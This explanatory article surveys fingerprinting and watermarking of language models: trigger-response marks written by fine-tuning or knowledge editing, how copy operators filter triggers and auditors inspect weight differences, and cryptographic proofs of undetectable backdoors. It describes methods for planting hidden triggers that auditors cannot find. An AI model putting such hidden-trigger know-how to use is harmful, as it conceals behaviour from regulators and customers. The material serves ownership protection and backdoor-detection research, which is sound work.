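# Imperceptibility of model watermarks and fingerprints: whether embedded marks leave detectable traces in outputs or weights

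## What it means for a mark to be imperceptible, and to whom

Model fingerprints and watermarks are secret marks that the owner of an AI model embeds in it to recognise copies. Owners want them because a model is expensive to train but easy to copy, and anyone who has its weights (the numbers set by training) can run it and sell access to it under another name. A mark is imperceptible if people who lack the secret cannot tell that it is there. How hard this is to achieve depends on who is looking for the mark and what they can examine.

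Suppose a company alters a language model so that one odd phrase draws a prearranged answer, then releases the model under a licence that requires users to credit it. In *From Construction to Injection* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025), the phrase joins the Chinese word for "unique" to the Russian word for "identifier", and the answer is the name of a language model, such as LLAMA. The company later suspects that another firm is running its model as a chatbot under a new name and without credit. It can't inspect the firm's computers, but it can open an account and type the phrase. If the chatbot gives the prearranged answer, that is evidence of copying, since an unrelated model is very unlikely to give it.

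In 2024, *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*, by pzc163, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, accused the makers of Llama3-V, a model that interprets images, of copying a Chinese model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. The Chinese team then tested both models on a skill that it had trained on private data and never announced, reading characters from bamboo strips more than 2,000 years old. On 1,000 images the two models gave the same answer 87% of the time, while every other pair of models in the comparison had no answers in common. Llama3-V made 236 mistakes and the Chinese model made 194, and they shared 182 of them. Llama3-V's developers apologised and admitted that their model was "very similar", according to Peng's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project*. Companies also mark models deliberately. When a model named Miqu appeared on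 Hugging Face in January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral said that a customer's employee had leaked it and described the leaked copy as watermarked, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*.

### Marks and how owners confirm them

The odd phrase in the company's test is a trigger, the input that makes a marked model give its secret response. A fingerprint is a trigger and response that the owner builds into a model in order to recognise a copy by querying it. A model watermark is a secret mark in the weights that the owner reads either directly from the weights, for instance as a string of bits, or from a statistical pattern in the model's outputs, such as a slight preference for certain word sequences. The bamboo characters served as an intrinsic fingerprint, a distinguishing trait that nobody planted. Using such a trait leaves the model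 unchanged, so there is no mark to hide.

The literature has no settled vocabulary. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, use "fingerprint" only for intrinsic traits and call everything embedded a watermark. *AdaptPrint* (2026) makes much the same distinction. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, call both intrinsic traits and embedded marks fingerprints. Liu and colleagues complain that a single mechanism, the trigger with its fixed response, has been called "instructional fingerprinting" in one paper and "backdoor watermarking" in another.

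Verifiability is the owner's ability to confirm the mark, including in a copy that someone has modified. The owner can err by claiming an unrelated model (a false match) or by failing to recognise a real copy (a false miss). Several papers, including those of Li and Xu, call this property "detectability", which can be confusing because the owner also wants outsiders to be unable to detect the mark. It is clearer to use that word only for detection by outsiders.

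The usual measure of verifiability is the fingerprint success rate, the share of test queries that produce the secret response. Li and colleagues wrote ten fingerprints into each model and sent each trigger 50 times, because a model that samples its words at random can reply differently each time. They counted a reply as a success if it began with an accepted answer. For a small Llama model, the success rate was zero before marking and 77.2% (386 of 500 replies) after they wrote in the fingerprints with AlphaEdit, a general method for editing a model's stored knowledge. The rate fell to 41% after they trained the marked model further on general instructions. For watermarks stored as bits, Xu and colleagues instead measure the share of bits that the owner recovers correctly. An unmarked model would score about 50% on this measure by chance.

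### Who might notice

An ordinary user does not know about the mark and would notice it only if an input close to the trigger produced the secret response, which would seem out of place. This is called accidental activation. Li and colleagues simulate it by inserting trigger phrases into everyday questions, such as one about the expression "thinking outside the box", and counting how often the secret response appears. A user who posts such an exchange online also publishes something close to the trigger.

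The operator of a copy, the firm with the chatbot in the example, is better placed. Every query passes through the operator's servers, so the owner hands over the trigger each time it checks. The operator's difficulty is to pick that one query out of the traffic without turning away paying customers. The standard tool is a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. For a text of T tokens (the words or word fragments that a model processes), it is

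perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(token | the tokens before it) ).

A text of two tokens to which the model gives probabilities of 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 has a perplexity of 100, the geometric mean of 10 and 1,000. Garbled text has high perplexity because hardly any of its tokens are predictable from the ones before. Using a Llama model to score text, Li and colleagues found that ordinary instructions averaged 68, with a standard deviation of 30. They class a query as abnormal if it scores more than three standard deviations above that average, or above about 159. Triggers made of random characters and words averaged 1,135, so a filter would catch them easily, though triggers made of real words score far lower. The operator can also monitor the model's replies. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* that a model that has memorised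 a secret response assigns it unusually high probability.

An auditor, meaning anyone who examines a model for hidden changes, may have only query access, which lets them choose their own questions but not see the owner's. Guessing the trigger is hopeless because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁰ four-token triggers. The auditor therefore has to look for side effects in ordinary behaviour, such as unexpectedly poor answers or the secret response appearing for inputs that only resemble the trigger. Statistical watermarks are easier to detect this way because, as Nasery and colleagues note, the pattern can spread from the queries for which the owner intended it to answers given to everyone else. Some services also reveal the probabilities behind each word, an intermediate level of access that Liu and colleagues call grey-box.

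An auditor with the weights can run unlimited queries, record the model's internal activations, search for triggers by optimisation instead of guesswork, and examine each weight matrix for anomalies. But the auditor lacks a baseline. A matrix may look unusual because of a fingerprint or because of ordinary training, and the auditor can only tell which by knowing what unmarked models look like.

The unmarked original, or reference model, provides that baseline. The auditor subtracts its weights from the suspect model's to get the weight difference, ΔW. If ΔW is zero everywhere, the suspect carries no mark that the original lacks. If it is not, the auditor knows where the weights changed and by how much, but not yet why, because ordinary fine-tuning also changes weights. This comparison is often possible when a firm adapts a public model and marks the result. If a company trains its own model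 and releases only the marked version, outsiders have no reference model to compare it with.

These are levels of access, and one party can have several. In the threat model of *Construction-Driven Injection* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026), the adversary holds the full weights and offers the public only a chat service. It can filter queries while the service runs and also study the weights for as long as it likes.

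Auditors also have different motives. A thief looks for the owner's mark to remove it or keep it from responding, while a regulator or customer may look for hidden behaviour because it could do harm. The two searches have much in common because fingerprinting borrows its technique from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants a trigger that makes a model misbehave. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a fingerprint's text can in principle be anything and ask publishers to keep harmful content out of it, but the mechanism does not enforce this. A fingerprinting method that no auditor can detect would therefore hide a malicious response from regulators and customers as well as it hides an owner's mark from thieves. Xu and colleagues found too little evidence to say whether methods for detecting or erasing malicious backdoors work equally well on owners' marks.

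Customers may also want to know which model a product is built on, even when nothing has been stolen. In March 2026 the software company Cursor launched a coding model without mentioning that it had built it on Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot said the use was authorised, but users were asking which model Cursor had used, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* recounts. An imperceptible fingerprint would not have helped them, because only the owner can read one.

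### The distinguishing game

A simple game makes precise what it means for an auditor to be unable to tell a marked model from an unmarked one. A referee tosses a fair coin and gives the auditor a marked model on heads or an unmarked one on tails. The auditor examines the model with whatever access the game allows and guesses whether it is marked. It is prudent to assume that the auditor knows how the marking method works and that only the particular trigger and response are secret. Nasery and colleagues likewise assume that their attacker knows the procedure but not the random choices behind a given fingerprint.

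An auditor's distinguishing advantage is the rate at which they flag marked models minus the rate at which they flag unmarked ones. An auditor who flags 60% of marked models and 48% of unmarked ones has an advantage of 0.12. If half the models are marked, this auditor is right about 60% of the marked models and 52% of the unmarked ones, or 56% overall. With that even split, the share of correct guesses is always one half plus half the advantage, so an advantage of 0 is no better than guessing and an advantage of 1 means the auditor is always right. Formal undetectability, the strictest version of imperceptibility, means that every auditor with a feasible amount of computing time has a negligible advantage.

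Anyone who wants to act on a detector's result needs to know how often it flags marked models and how often it flags unmarked ones, not just its advantage, which is the difference between the two rates. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 models carry a mark. The auditor above would flag 60 of them along with 4,752 unmarked models, so only about one flag in eighty would be right. A more cautious auditor who flags 13% of marked models and 1% of unmarked ones has the same advantage of 0.12, but would flag 13 marked models and 99 unmarked ones, so about one flag in nine would be right.

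The choice of unmarked model also matters. If the marked model has been fine-tuned and the unmarked one is the original, an auditor can tell them apart by detecting the fine-tuning, without learning anything about the mark. A fair comparison needs two models with the same history apart from the mark. Even then, an auditor may be nearly certain that a model carries a fingerprint without knowing which phrase triggers it.

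### Narrower definitions in the literature

Most work on fingerprints holds them to a lower standard than this. Li and colleagues call a fingerprint imperceptible if its triggers do not activate by accident in normal use (user-side imperceptibility) and look enough like normal inputs that an adversary would struggle to identify and filter them (model-side imperceptibility). Model-side imperceptibility concerns the probability a language model assigns to the trigger, which they measure chiefly by perplexity, and does not cover traces inside the model.

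It is hard to design a trigger that ordinary users never type and that also passes a perplexity filter. Text that people never type tends to be strange and so has high perplexity, while a fluent English phrase passes the filter but may turn up in a user's question. Mixing languages within a trigger is one attempt to solve this problem, which concerns only ordinary users and the operator who filters queries. Li and colleagues also assume an attacker who already knows that the model carries a fingerprint but not its details, and so only has to work out which incoming query is the trigger.

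Other definitions differ in scope. Nasery and colleagues list criteria from earlier work, including "stealthiness", which means that the query should not be easy to detect. They observe that the field has no standard metric even for that. Xu and colleagues' definition is closer to the distinguishing game because it requires the fingerprint itself to be hard for outsiders to detect or isolate, whatever they examine.

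The gap is clearest in the work of Cui and colleagues, who adopt the two-sided definition. They assume an adversary who has every weight of the marked model, but their definition of imperceptibility covers only what that adversary could learn from the queries. A fingerprint could fully meet this definition and still be obvious to anyone who subtracts the reference model's weights from the marked model's.

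## How fine-tuning and knowledge editing write a fingerprint into weights

An owner can write a fingerprint into a model by fine-tuning or by knowledge editing, and the weight changes an auditor finds by subtracting the reference model's weights depend on the method. Fine-tuning trains the finished model a little further, here on examples of the trigger followed by the secret response. In knowledge editing, the owner calculates a change to a few weight matrices that makes the model give a new answer to a chosen input. Researchers developed editing to correct outdated facts without retraining a model, and later adapted it to fingerprints.

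### Fine-tuning

To fine-tune a fingerprint into a model, the owner writes a set of trigger-response pairs and adjusts the weights to minimise

loss = −Σ log p(response | trigger),

which falls as the secret responses become more probable. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change. Take one matrix W that receives a vector x and outputs Wx, and let g be the vector that records how the loss responds to small changes in that output. One step of plain gradient descent on one token subtracts a small multiple of gxᵀ from W. Every row of gxᵀ is a multiple of x, so a single step leaves a very simple trace. But training adds up a great many such terms, from different tokens and texts, in all the model's matrices, and their sum points in many directions at once.

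Instructional Fingerprinting, which Jiashu Xu and colleagues published in 2024, is a standard baseline in later work. Its triggers are scrambled strings in several languages, placed inside a mock exchange between a user and an assistant. Wang, Liu and colleagues reproduced the method in *FPEdit* (2025) by fine-tuning whole models for three passes through the training data. That data also includes ordinary dialogue, because a model trained only on a few strange trigger-response pairs tends to overfit to them and lose some of its other abilities.

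The proportion of ordinary data varies. Wang and colleagues mixed ten fingerprint pairs with 50 ordinary instructions for their fine-tuning baseline, and Li and colleagues used the same ratio. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) set the ordinary share at a quarter and drew it from text the original model had generated. After every training step, they also moved the weights three quarters of the way back to their original values, which amounts to penalizing the size of ΔW.

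They chose responses with the same aim. A model normally answers "German" when asked for the official language of Germany, but their fingerprint makes it answer "Deutsch". To find such answers, they rank the possible next tokens by probability, exclude the most likely ones that together account for 80%, and pick at random from the next three. They hypothesized that a completely random response does more damage because the weights have to change more to produce it.

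LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer numbers. The owner freezes an m × n weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B (m × r) and A (r × n). The adapted model uses W + BA, usually with BA multiplied by a constant. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows, and the rank of BA cannot exceed r. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. But once the owner adds BA to W, practically all 16.8 million entries differ from the original.

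Small fine-tuning runs sometimes fail to write every fingerprint. When Li and colleagues used LoRA to write ten fingerprints into each of three models, only six worked in each, even when the model always gave its most probable answer. But they chose a learning rate that balanced writing the fingerprints against protecting the model's other knowledge, so the result is weak evidence of what fine-tuning can do without that compromise. Nasery and colleagues wrote 24,576 fingerprints into a Llama model with eight billion weights.

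### Feed-forward layers as memories

Knowledge editing relies on a theory of where a model keeps its facts. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately with two matrices:

k = σ(W_in x), v = W_out k.

Here x is the input vector to the feed-forward layer and σ is a simple non-linear function. Geva and colleagues (2021) observed that such layers can act as key-value memories, in which the key k represents the model's current input and the value v represents the information it retrieves in response. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the second matrix, W_out, as a shared store of these pairs. If W_out k is close to the right v for many pairs, the matrix holds all of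 them, and adding another is a linear algebra problem. Below, W means W_out.

To locate the right layers, Meng and colleagues took 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, already knew. For example, it could complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They added noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27% to 8.5%. They then kept the noise but restored selected activations to their original values. Restoring feed-forward outputs across ten middle layers at the last token of the name recovered 6.6 percentage points on average. Restoring attention outputs at that token recovered only 1.6.

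This procedure, causal tracing, is the "locate" step in locate-then-edit methods, but editors can skip it. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements in language models, uses a software toolkit's default layer instead. Fingerprinting papers also take many of their settings from such toolkits, and their choice of layers varies. Wang and colleagues edited layers 4 to 8 of their Llama models, while Li and colleagues edited layers 13 to 17 of theirs.

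### The rank-one update

Meng and colleagues named their method Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It begins with the key, k\*. They run the subject's name through the model after each of 50 short random texts and average the resulting keys at the name's last token, so that the edit will work in varied contexts. Next they search for a value, v\*, that makes the model produce the new answer when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A second term in the search keeps the model's idea of what the subject is close to the original. The weights stay fixed until both vectors are ready, and then change in one step:

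Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

Ŵ is the edited matrix, and v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the wanted value and the current one. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys the model computes from Wikipedia text. C shows which directions ordinary keys use most (the paper calls it an uncentred covariance), and multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, turns the update away from those directions. The denominator is a number that scales the update so that Ŵk\* equals v\* exactly. Ŵ has the smallest squared error on the old keys of all the matrices that meet this condition. The update is a column, Λ, times a row (the superscript ᵀ turns a column into a row), so its rank is one.

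A two-dimensional example makes this concrete. Let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, and let C be the identity too. The key is (1, 2) and the wanted value is (3, 1). The current value is (1, 2), so the gap is (2, −1). The denominator is 1² + 2² = 5, which makes Λ equal to (0.4, −0.2). Multiplying this column by the row (1, 2) gives an update with rows

(0.4, 0.8) and (−0.2, −0.4),

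and an edited matrix with rows (1.4, 0.8) and (−0.2, 0.6). For the key, the edited matrix returns 1.4 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 3 and −0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1, as wanted. The input (2, −1), which is at right angles to the key, still returns (2, −1). Inputs between these extremes change in part: (1, 1) now returns (2.2, 0.4). A text whose key overlaps with the trigger's can therefore pick up some of the secret response, which is one way for accidental activation to occur.

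Both rows of the update are multiples of (1, 2), so anyone who has the update can find the key's direction. In a real model, C is not the identity, and the rows point along C⁻¹k\* instead. If ordinary keys made heavy use of the first coordinate, so that C had 4 and 1 on its diagonal, the rows would be roughly (0.12, 0.94) and (−0.06, −0.47). The update would still produce the intended value, but with much less weight on the first coordinate.

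### Protecting existing knowledge

ROME limits the disturbance to old keys without eliminating it. *AlphaEdit* (2024), by Fang, Jiang and colleagues, adds a projection that eliminates it for a chosen set of keys. As Cui and colleagues set out the method, the owner collects the keys to protect as the columns of a matrix K₀ and finds the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ whose eigenvalues are zero. These are the directions that none of the protected keys uses. With those eigenvectors as the columns of Û, the matrix P = ÛÛᵀ strips out of any vector everything except its component along the unused directions. An update of the form ΔP then satisfies

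(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀,

so the matrix gives the same output as before for every protected key. This guarantee is exact only if the eigenvalues are exactly zero. In practice the owner sets a threshold, which was 0.02 for both Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues, and accepts a small disturbance.

Within this constraint, AlphaEdit trades the error on the new key against the size of the update. For a single key k and wanted value v, the solution is

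ΔP = (v − Wk)(Pk)ᵀ / (1 + ‖Pk‖²),

where ‖Pk‖ is the length of the projected key. Suppose that the input (1, 0) in the earlier example needs protection. P then keeps only the second coordinate, so the projected key is (0, 2) and the update has rows (0, 0.8) and (0, −0.4). The protected input still returns (1, 0), but the trigger's key now returns (2.6, 1.2), which is only 80% of the way to (3, 1). Repeating the calculation on the remaining gap brings the total to 96%. The rows no longer point along the key itself, only along the part of it that survives the projection.

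Hypernetwork editors replace the formula with a second neural network that learns to produce weight changes. RLEdit, from 2025, trains this network by reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues report that the reward rises when the edit succeeds, unrelated knowledge stays intact, earlier edits survive and the weights change little. RLEdit's fingerprints withstood later training better than AlphaEdit's. Their success rate fell only to 74.4% in the test that cut AlphaEdit's to 41%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to formula-based edits concentrating a fingerprint in a limited set of weights.

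### What fingerprinting adds

ROME uses random contexts when computing the key so that a corrected fact holds however someone phrases the question. A fingerprint only has to respond to its exact trigger, so in FPEdit, Wang and colleagues compute the key from the trigger alone. The usual search for the value only raises the probability of the wanted answer, which can leave other tokens with high probability. After they used AlphaEdit to attach the response "LLAMA" to the trigger "UNIQUE IDENTIFIER", the five most likely first tokens still included "COLUMN" and "column", and further fine-tuning made the model answer "column". FPEdit adds a term to the search that lowers the probability of all other tokens in the vocabulary at each position of the response. With this term, both tokens dropped out of the top five, and the model still answered "LLAMA" after fine-tuning.

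Li and colleagues object that this spreads the effort over many tokens that were never likely to appear. Their own method, MCEdit, penalises only the strongest rival, with the margin loss

max(0, log p(strongest rival) − log p(target) + τ).

The loss is zero once the target leads by the margin τ. With τ = 1, the value used for the Llama model, the target must be about 2.7 times as probable as the next most likely alternative. MCEdit also attaches several acceptable responses to each trigger, typically five, and raises their average log-probability, adjusted for length. For the trigger that means "unique identifier", the responses are LLAMA, QWEN, MISTRAL, GLM and VICUNA. If a later change to the model suppresses one response, the model can still give another. After 40% of the Llama model's weights were set to zero by pruning, which removes less important weights, the success rate was 90%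 with several responses and 81.4% with one. Accepting more responses also makes it more likely that an unrelated model will match by accident, although the unmarked models in these tests never did.

The response can carry more information than a name. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EditMark*, encode bits in the choice and order of correct answers to a mathematical question. They call the result a watermark, but the owner reads it by asking questions, as with a fingerprint. Suppose a question asks for two different whole numbers strictly between 0 and 4. It has six correct ordered answers, which the owner can number from 0 to 5: "1, 2", "1, 3", "2, 1", "2, 3", "3, 1" and "3, 2". To store the bits 11, which is 3 in binary, the owner edits the model to answer "2, 3". EditMark's questions ask for five different numbers out of 89, which allows 89 × 88 × 87 × 86 × 85 answers, or about 4.98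 billion, enough for 32 bits per question.

A response this specific tolerates little error, and a single AlphaEdit update can fall short of its target, as in the small example. EditMark therefore edits one layer in up to three rounds, stopping early if the remaining gap is small enough. It also adds random noise to the keys used to calculate part of each update, because pruning and similar attacks shift the keys in roughly that way. Writing 32 bits took less than 20 seconds, compared with an average of 6,875 seconds for fine-tuning, and the owner could read all 32 bits back from the five models tested.

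In *PREE*, Yue, Xu and colleagues (2025) build each trigger from a secret prefix and an ordinary question. The prefix is a short passage about an invented scenario, and without it the model should give its usual answer. They edited models so that 100 prefixed questions about places each produced the invented name "Virendale". For each question, they chose the prefix that best balanced fluency against closeness in meaning to the question alone. The edits succeeded 92% of the time on Llama 3 and 98% on Qwen 2.5 with these prefixes, compared with 75% and 69% with random story prefixes. The weight update follows AlphaEdit, with protected keys estimated from 10,000 pieces of Wikipedia knowledge.

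Cui and colleagues adjust the update after solving for it. Their triggers mix languages with relatively little training data, and they suspect that later fine-tuning, mostly on English and Chinese, will barely affect the directions those languages use. They estimate these directions from Wikipedia text in the trigger's language and shrink the part of the update outside them, by a quarter in most of their models. This partly undoes AlphaEdit's guarantee, because the reshaped update can have a component along protected keys. If the language's main direction in the small example is (1, 1), the update's rows become (0.1, 0.7) and (−0.05, −0.35), and the output for the protected input (1, 0) shifts by (0.1, −0.05).

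### What the changes look like in the weights

The methods differ in how many matrices they change and in the shape of the change within each one.

| Method | Matrices changed | Shape of ΔW in each matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All trained matrices | Many directions, with no set limit on rank |
| LoRA | Each matrix the owner adapts | Rank at most r |
| ROME | One feed-forward matrix | Rank one, with rows along C⁻¹k\* |
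| EditMark | One feed-forward matrix | Rank at most four for 32 bits written in three rounds |
| FPEdit | One feed-forward matrix in each of five or six neighbouring layers | Rank at most ten for ten triggers, with rows in the unused directions |
| MCEdit, AlphaEdit version | One feed-forward matrix in each of five neighbouring layers | Rank at most ten for ten triggers, with rows in the unused directions |
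| MCEdit, RLEdit version | Two to twelve feed-forward matrices, depending on the model | Learned by the hypernetwork, with no direction fixed in advance |

The size of an edit depends on the response as well as the method. When C is the identity, the size of a ROME update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is the length of the gap divided by the length of the key. A response far from what the model would otherwise produce tends to need a larger gap, and so a larger edit. This is consistent with Nasery and colleagues' preference for plausible responses when fine-tuning.

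Advocates of knowledge editing often present it as less invasive because it changes fewer weights. Yue and colleagues report a "parameter alteration" of 3% for PREE and 80% for fingerprints written by full fine-tuning, but it is unclear what these figures measure. The accompanying plot shows hidden activations instead of weights, and elsewhere the paper gives PREE's change as both below 0.03 and below 0.03%, which differ by a factor of 100. For FPEdit on LLaMA2-7B, the changed weights can be counted directly. FPEdit edits five matrices of 4,096 by 11,008 entries, which hold about 225 million of the model's 6.7 billion weights, or 3.3%, and it changes nearly every entry in them.

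A low count is a poor guide to how hard the change is to detect, because an auditor with a reference model can examine how the change is arranged. Singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its main directions, reveal this arrangement. If ΔW for one of these matrices has an overall size of 1 and a rank of one, it has one singular value of 1 and the rest are zero. Random noise of the same overall size would be spread across 4,096 singular values, the largest of them about 0.025. The edit's largest singular value is therefore about 40 times that of the noise, even though the total change is the same size.

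Low rank alone doesn't reveal a fingerprint either, since ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA also leaves low-rank changes. The location of the changes is stronger evidence, because ordinary fine-tuning would rarely change only the second feed-forward matrix in five neighbouring layers. A single fine-tuning step can match an edit exactly. In the 2×2 example, one gradient step of size 0.2 on half the squared error would produce the same update as ROME. But fine-tuning repeats such steps across many texts and matrices, so the trigger's contribution mixes with everything else the model learned in that run, while an edit keeps it separate. Without a reference model, though, the auditor would have to find the edit's few directions inside W itself, among thousands of others from ordinary training.

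## What proofs say about undetectable changes to weights

Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, no feasible search of the weights can reveal a mark. Their theorems concern backdoors, but the same mathematics applies when an owner plants a mark. Most of the theorems deal with classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and the trigger is usually a small secret change to an input rather than a fixed phrase.

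### Levels of access and standards of proof

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays a contractor to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest contractor could return a model that scores well on the bank's test data but approves anyone who alters a few digits of an application in a secret way. The backdoor is undetectable if the bank cannot tell this model from one that the agreed training algorithm would have produced. This is the distinguishing game, with honestly trained models as the unmarked ones.

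A change is black-box undetectable if the bank cannot detect it by submitting inputs and reading outputs. It is white-box undetectable if the bank cannot detect it even with a complete description of the model, including every weight. In both cases the bank may use any test that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. A proof of undetectability covers all such tests, including those nobody has invented yet, so it is stronger than a finding that existing detectors fail.

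A stricter standard, statistical undetectability, puts no limit on the auditor's computing time. It requires the total variation distance between the distributions of marked and honest models to be very small. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, and it equals the best distinguishing advantage any auditor could achieve. If the distance is 0.1 and half the models are marked, no auditor can be right more than 55% of the time.

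Computational undetectability is weaker, because it allows the two distributions to differ greatly as long as no feasible test can tell them apart. For example, a program that stretches a 128-bit secret into a million bits can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so the total variation distance between its output and true randomness is almost 1. But no computer could finish the obvious test, which is to try every secret, and for a good generator nobody knows a much faster one. Like nearly all cryptography, these guarantees depend on unproved assumptions that certain problems are hard.

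### Signatures hidden from queries

Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message with a digital signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to add such a check to any classifier. The altered model treats part of its input as a message and another part as a signature, and it changes its answer only if the signature is valid. An auditor limited to queries would have to forge a signature to find a single input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

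Having the weights doesn't help an auditor find such an input either. But the auditor may well see that the model contains a signature check, since Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it. The auditor would then know that the model carries a mark but be unable to trigger it.

This design also prevents someone who has seen many signed inputs from producing a new one, a property Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) connects such backdoors with watermarking and ownership, and proves non-replicability for an adversary who holds the model and can request signed examples. This would help owners of fingerprints, because a fixed phrase stops being useful once the operator of a copy has recognised it in the query log. With signatures, the owner could send a fresh trigger at every check. In a text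 query, though, a signature would look like a random string unless the owner disguised it, and perplexity filters catch random strings easily.

### Random weights that are not quite random

For white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues use much simpler models with one hidden layer. A random number generator sets the hidden layer's weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. In the main version, called Random Fourier Features, each hidden unit applies a cosine to a random combination of the inputs.

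A dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and training algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. The tampered numbers look like independent draws from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) in every direction except a secret one, along which they bunch together at regular intervals. Moving an input along that direction flips the sign of all the cosines, which flips the classification. Detecting the bunching without knowing the direction is the Continuous Learning With Errors problem. This is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the new encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on those lattice problems being hard. A second version uses a different kind of hidden unit and depends on another hard problem, Sparse PCA.

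Because the trainer tampers only with the randomness, a client can block this backdoor by supplying the random numbers and verifying that the trainer used them. The secret is also the same for every input, so anyone who sees one activated input can activate others. An owner who checked a suspected copy would risk revealing the secret to observers the first time. The 2022 constructions offered owners either a trigger that observers could not reuse or a mark that was invisible in the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether natural training procedures allow both.

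Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the cosine version with ordinary numerical software, which shows that the construction needs no special cryptographic tools. Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models in weights or behaviour. These results are only weak evidence that the backdoor is hard to detect, because most of the tests used an approximation of the distribution in the proof, and a standard statistical test could miss the pattern even if a better feasible test existed.

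### A sparse direction under noise

Random hidden weights have a known distribution, which defines what an honest model looks like. A trained image classifier has one fixed set of weights and no such distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) creates one by adding independent Gaussian noise to some columns of the weight matrices in the classifier's final layers. The honest model is the original plus this noise. The backdoored model has the same kind of noise plus a component along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates.

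Choudhary and colleagues use the noise to define what counts as a clean model. They argue that a model with only the noise has no trigger and gives essentially the same answers as the original, so a sound detector must pass it. In their tests, the noisy models agreed with the originals on 97.17% to 99.97% of inputs, depending on the model and dataset. Any detector that flags the backdoored models must therefore tell them apart from the noisy ones.

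That task is equivalent to Sparse PCA. Ordinary principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the directions along which data vary most. In the sparse detection problem, someone receives a set of vectors and must decide whether they come from

N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ).

The first distribution is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every direction. In the second, the variance rises to 1 + θ along a secret direction v, most of whose entries are zero.

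The proof shows that a fast test for the backdoor would also give a fast solution to the Sparse PCA problem, which specialists believe has none. Someone with such a test could take any set of vectors from the problem, scale them, add them to the columns of the original classifier and run the test on the result. If the test found a backdoor, that would mean the vectors contained a secret direction. Knowing the original weights does not help with detection, because the person solving the problem in this argument knows them too.

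Suppose an auditor examines 128 columns of 4,096 numbers, with θ = 2 and a secret direction spread equally over 64 coordinates. Each of those coordinates has a variance of only 1.03, and with 128 samples the auditor's estimate of a variance is typically off by about 0.125. Singular values don't expose the direction either, because the secret component has a singular value of about 16, while the noise alone has singular values of up to about 75. An auditor who guessed the right 64 coordinates would immediately see the variance of 3 along the secret direction, but there are more than 10¹⁴¹ ways to choose them. A knowledge edit with no added noise stands out because its few large singular values are not hidden, whereas the noise here has about 45 times the overall size of the secret component.

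The guarantee is weaker than the one for signatures. It depends on the planted clique conjecture, which holds that no fast algorithm can detect a small group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. The conjecture implies only that an auditor's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider, with no stated rate. In the example, an auditor who knows the noise level can add up the squares of all 524,288 changes. The expected total is 524,288 for noise alone and 256 higher with the secret component, while random variation in the total is about 1,024. This crude test has an advantage of about 0.10. If the layer becomes a hundred times as wide, and the numbers of columns and secret coordinates grow tenfold, the advantage falls only to about 0.03.

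Choudhary and colleagues tried the method on three kinds of image classifier and three datasets. The vision transformers lost at most 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, while the two convolutional networks, an older design, lost between 5.9 and 9.1 points. Noise alone lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so nearly all the loss came from the secret component, and an auditor could use that loss to detect the backdoor. On photographs of house numbers, one of the convolutional networks averaged 94.3% with noise alone and 85.2% with the backdoor, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 5.2 points. Measuring accuracy would distinguish most of these backdoored models from the ones with only noise. The theorem implies that this gap closes in very wide layers, but it was large at the sizes tested.

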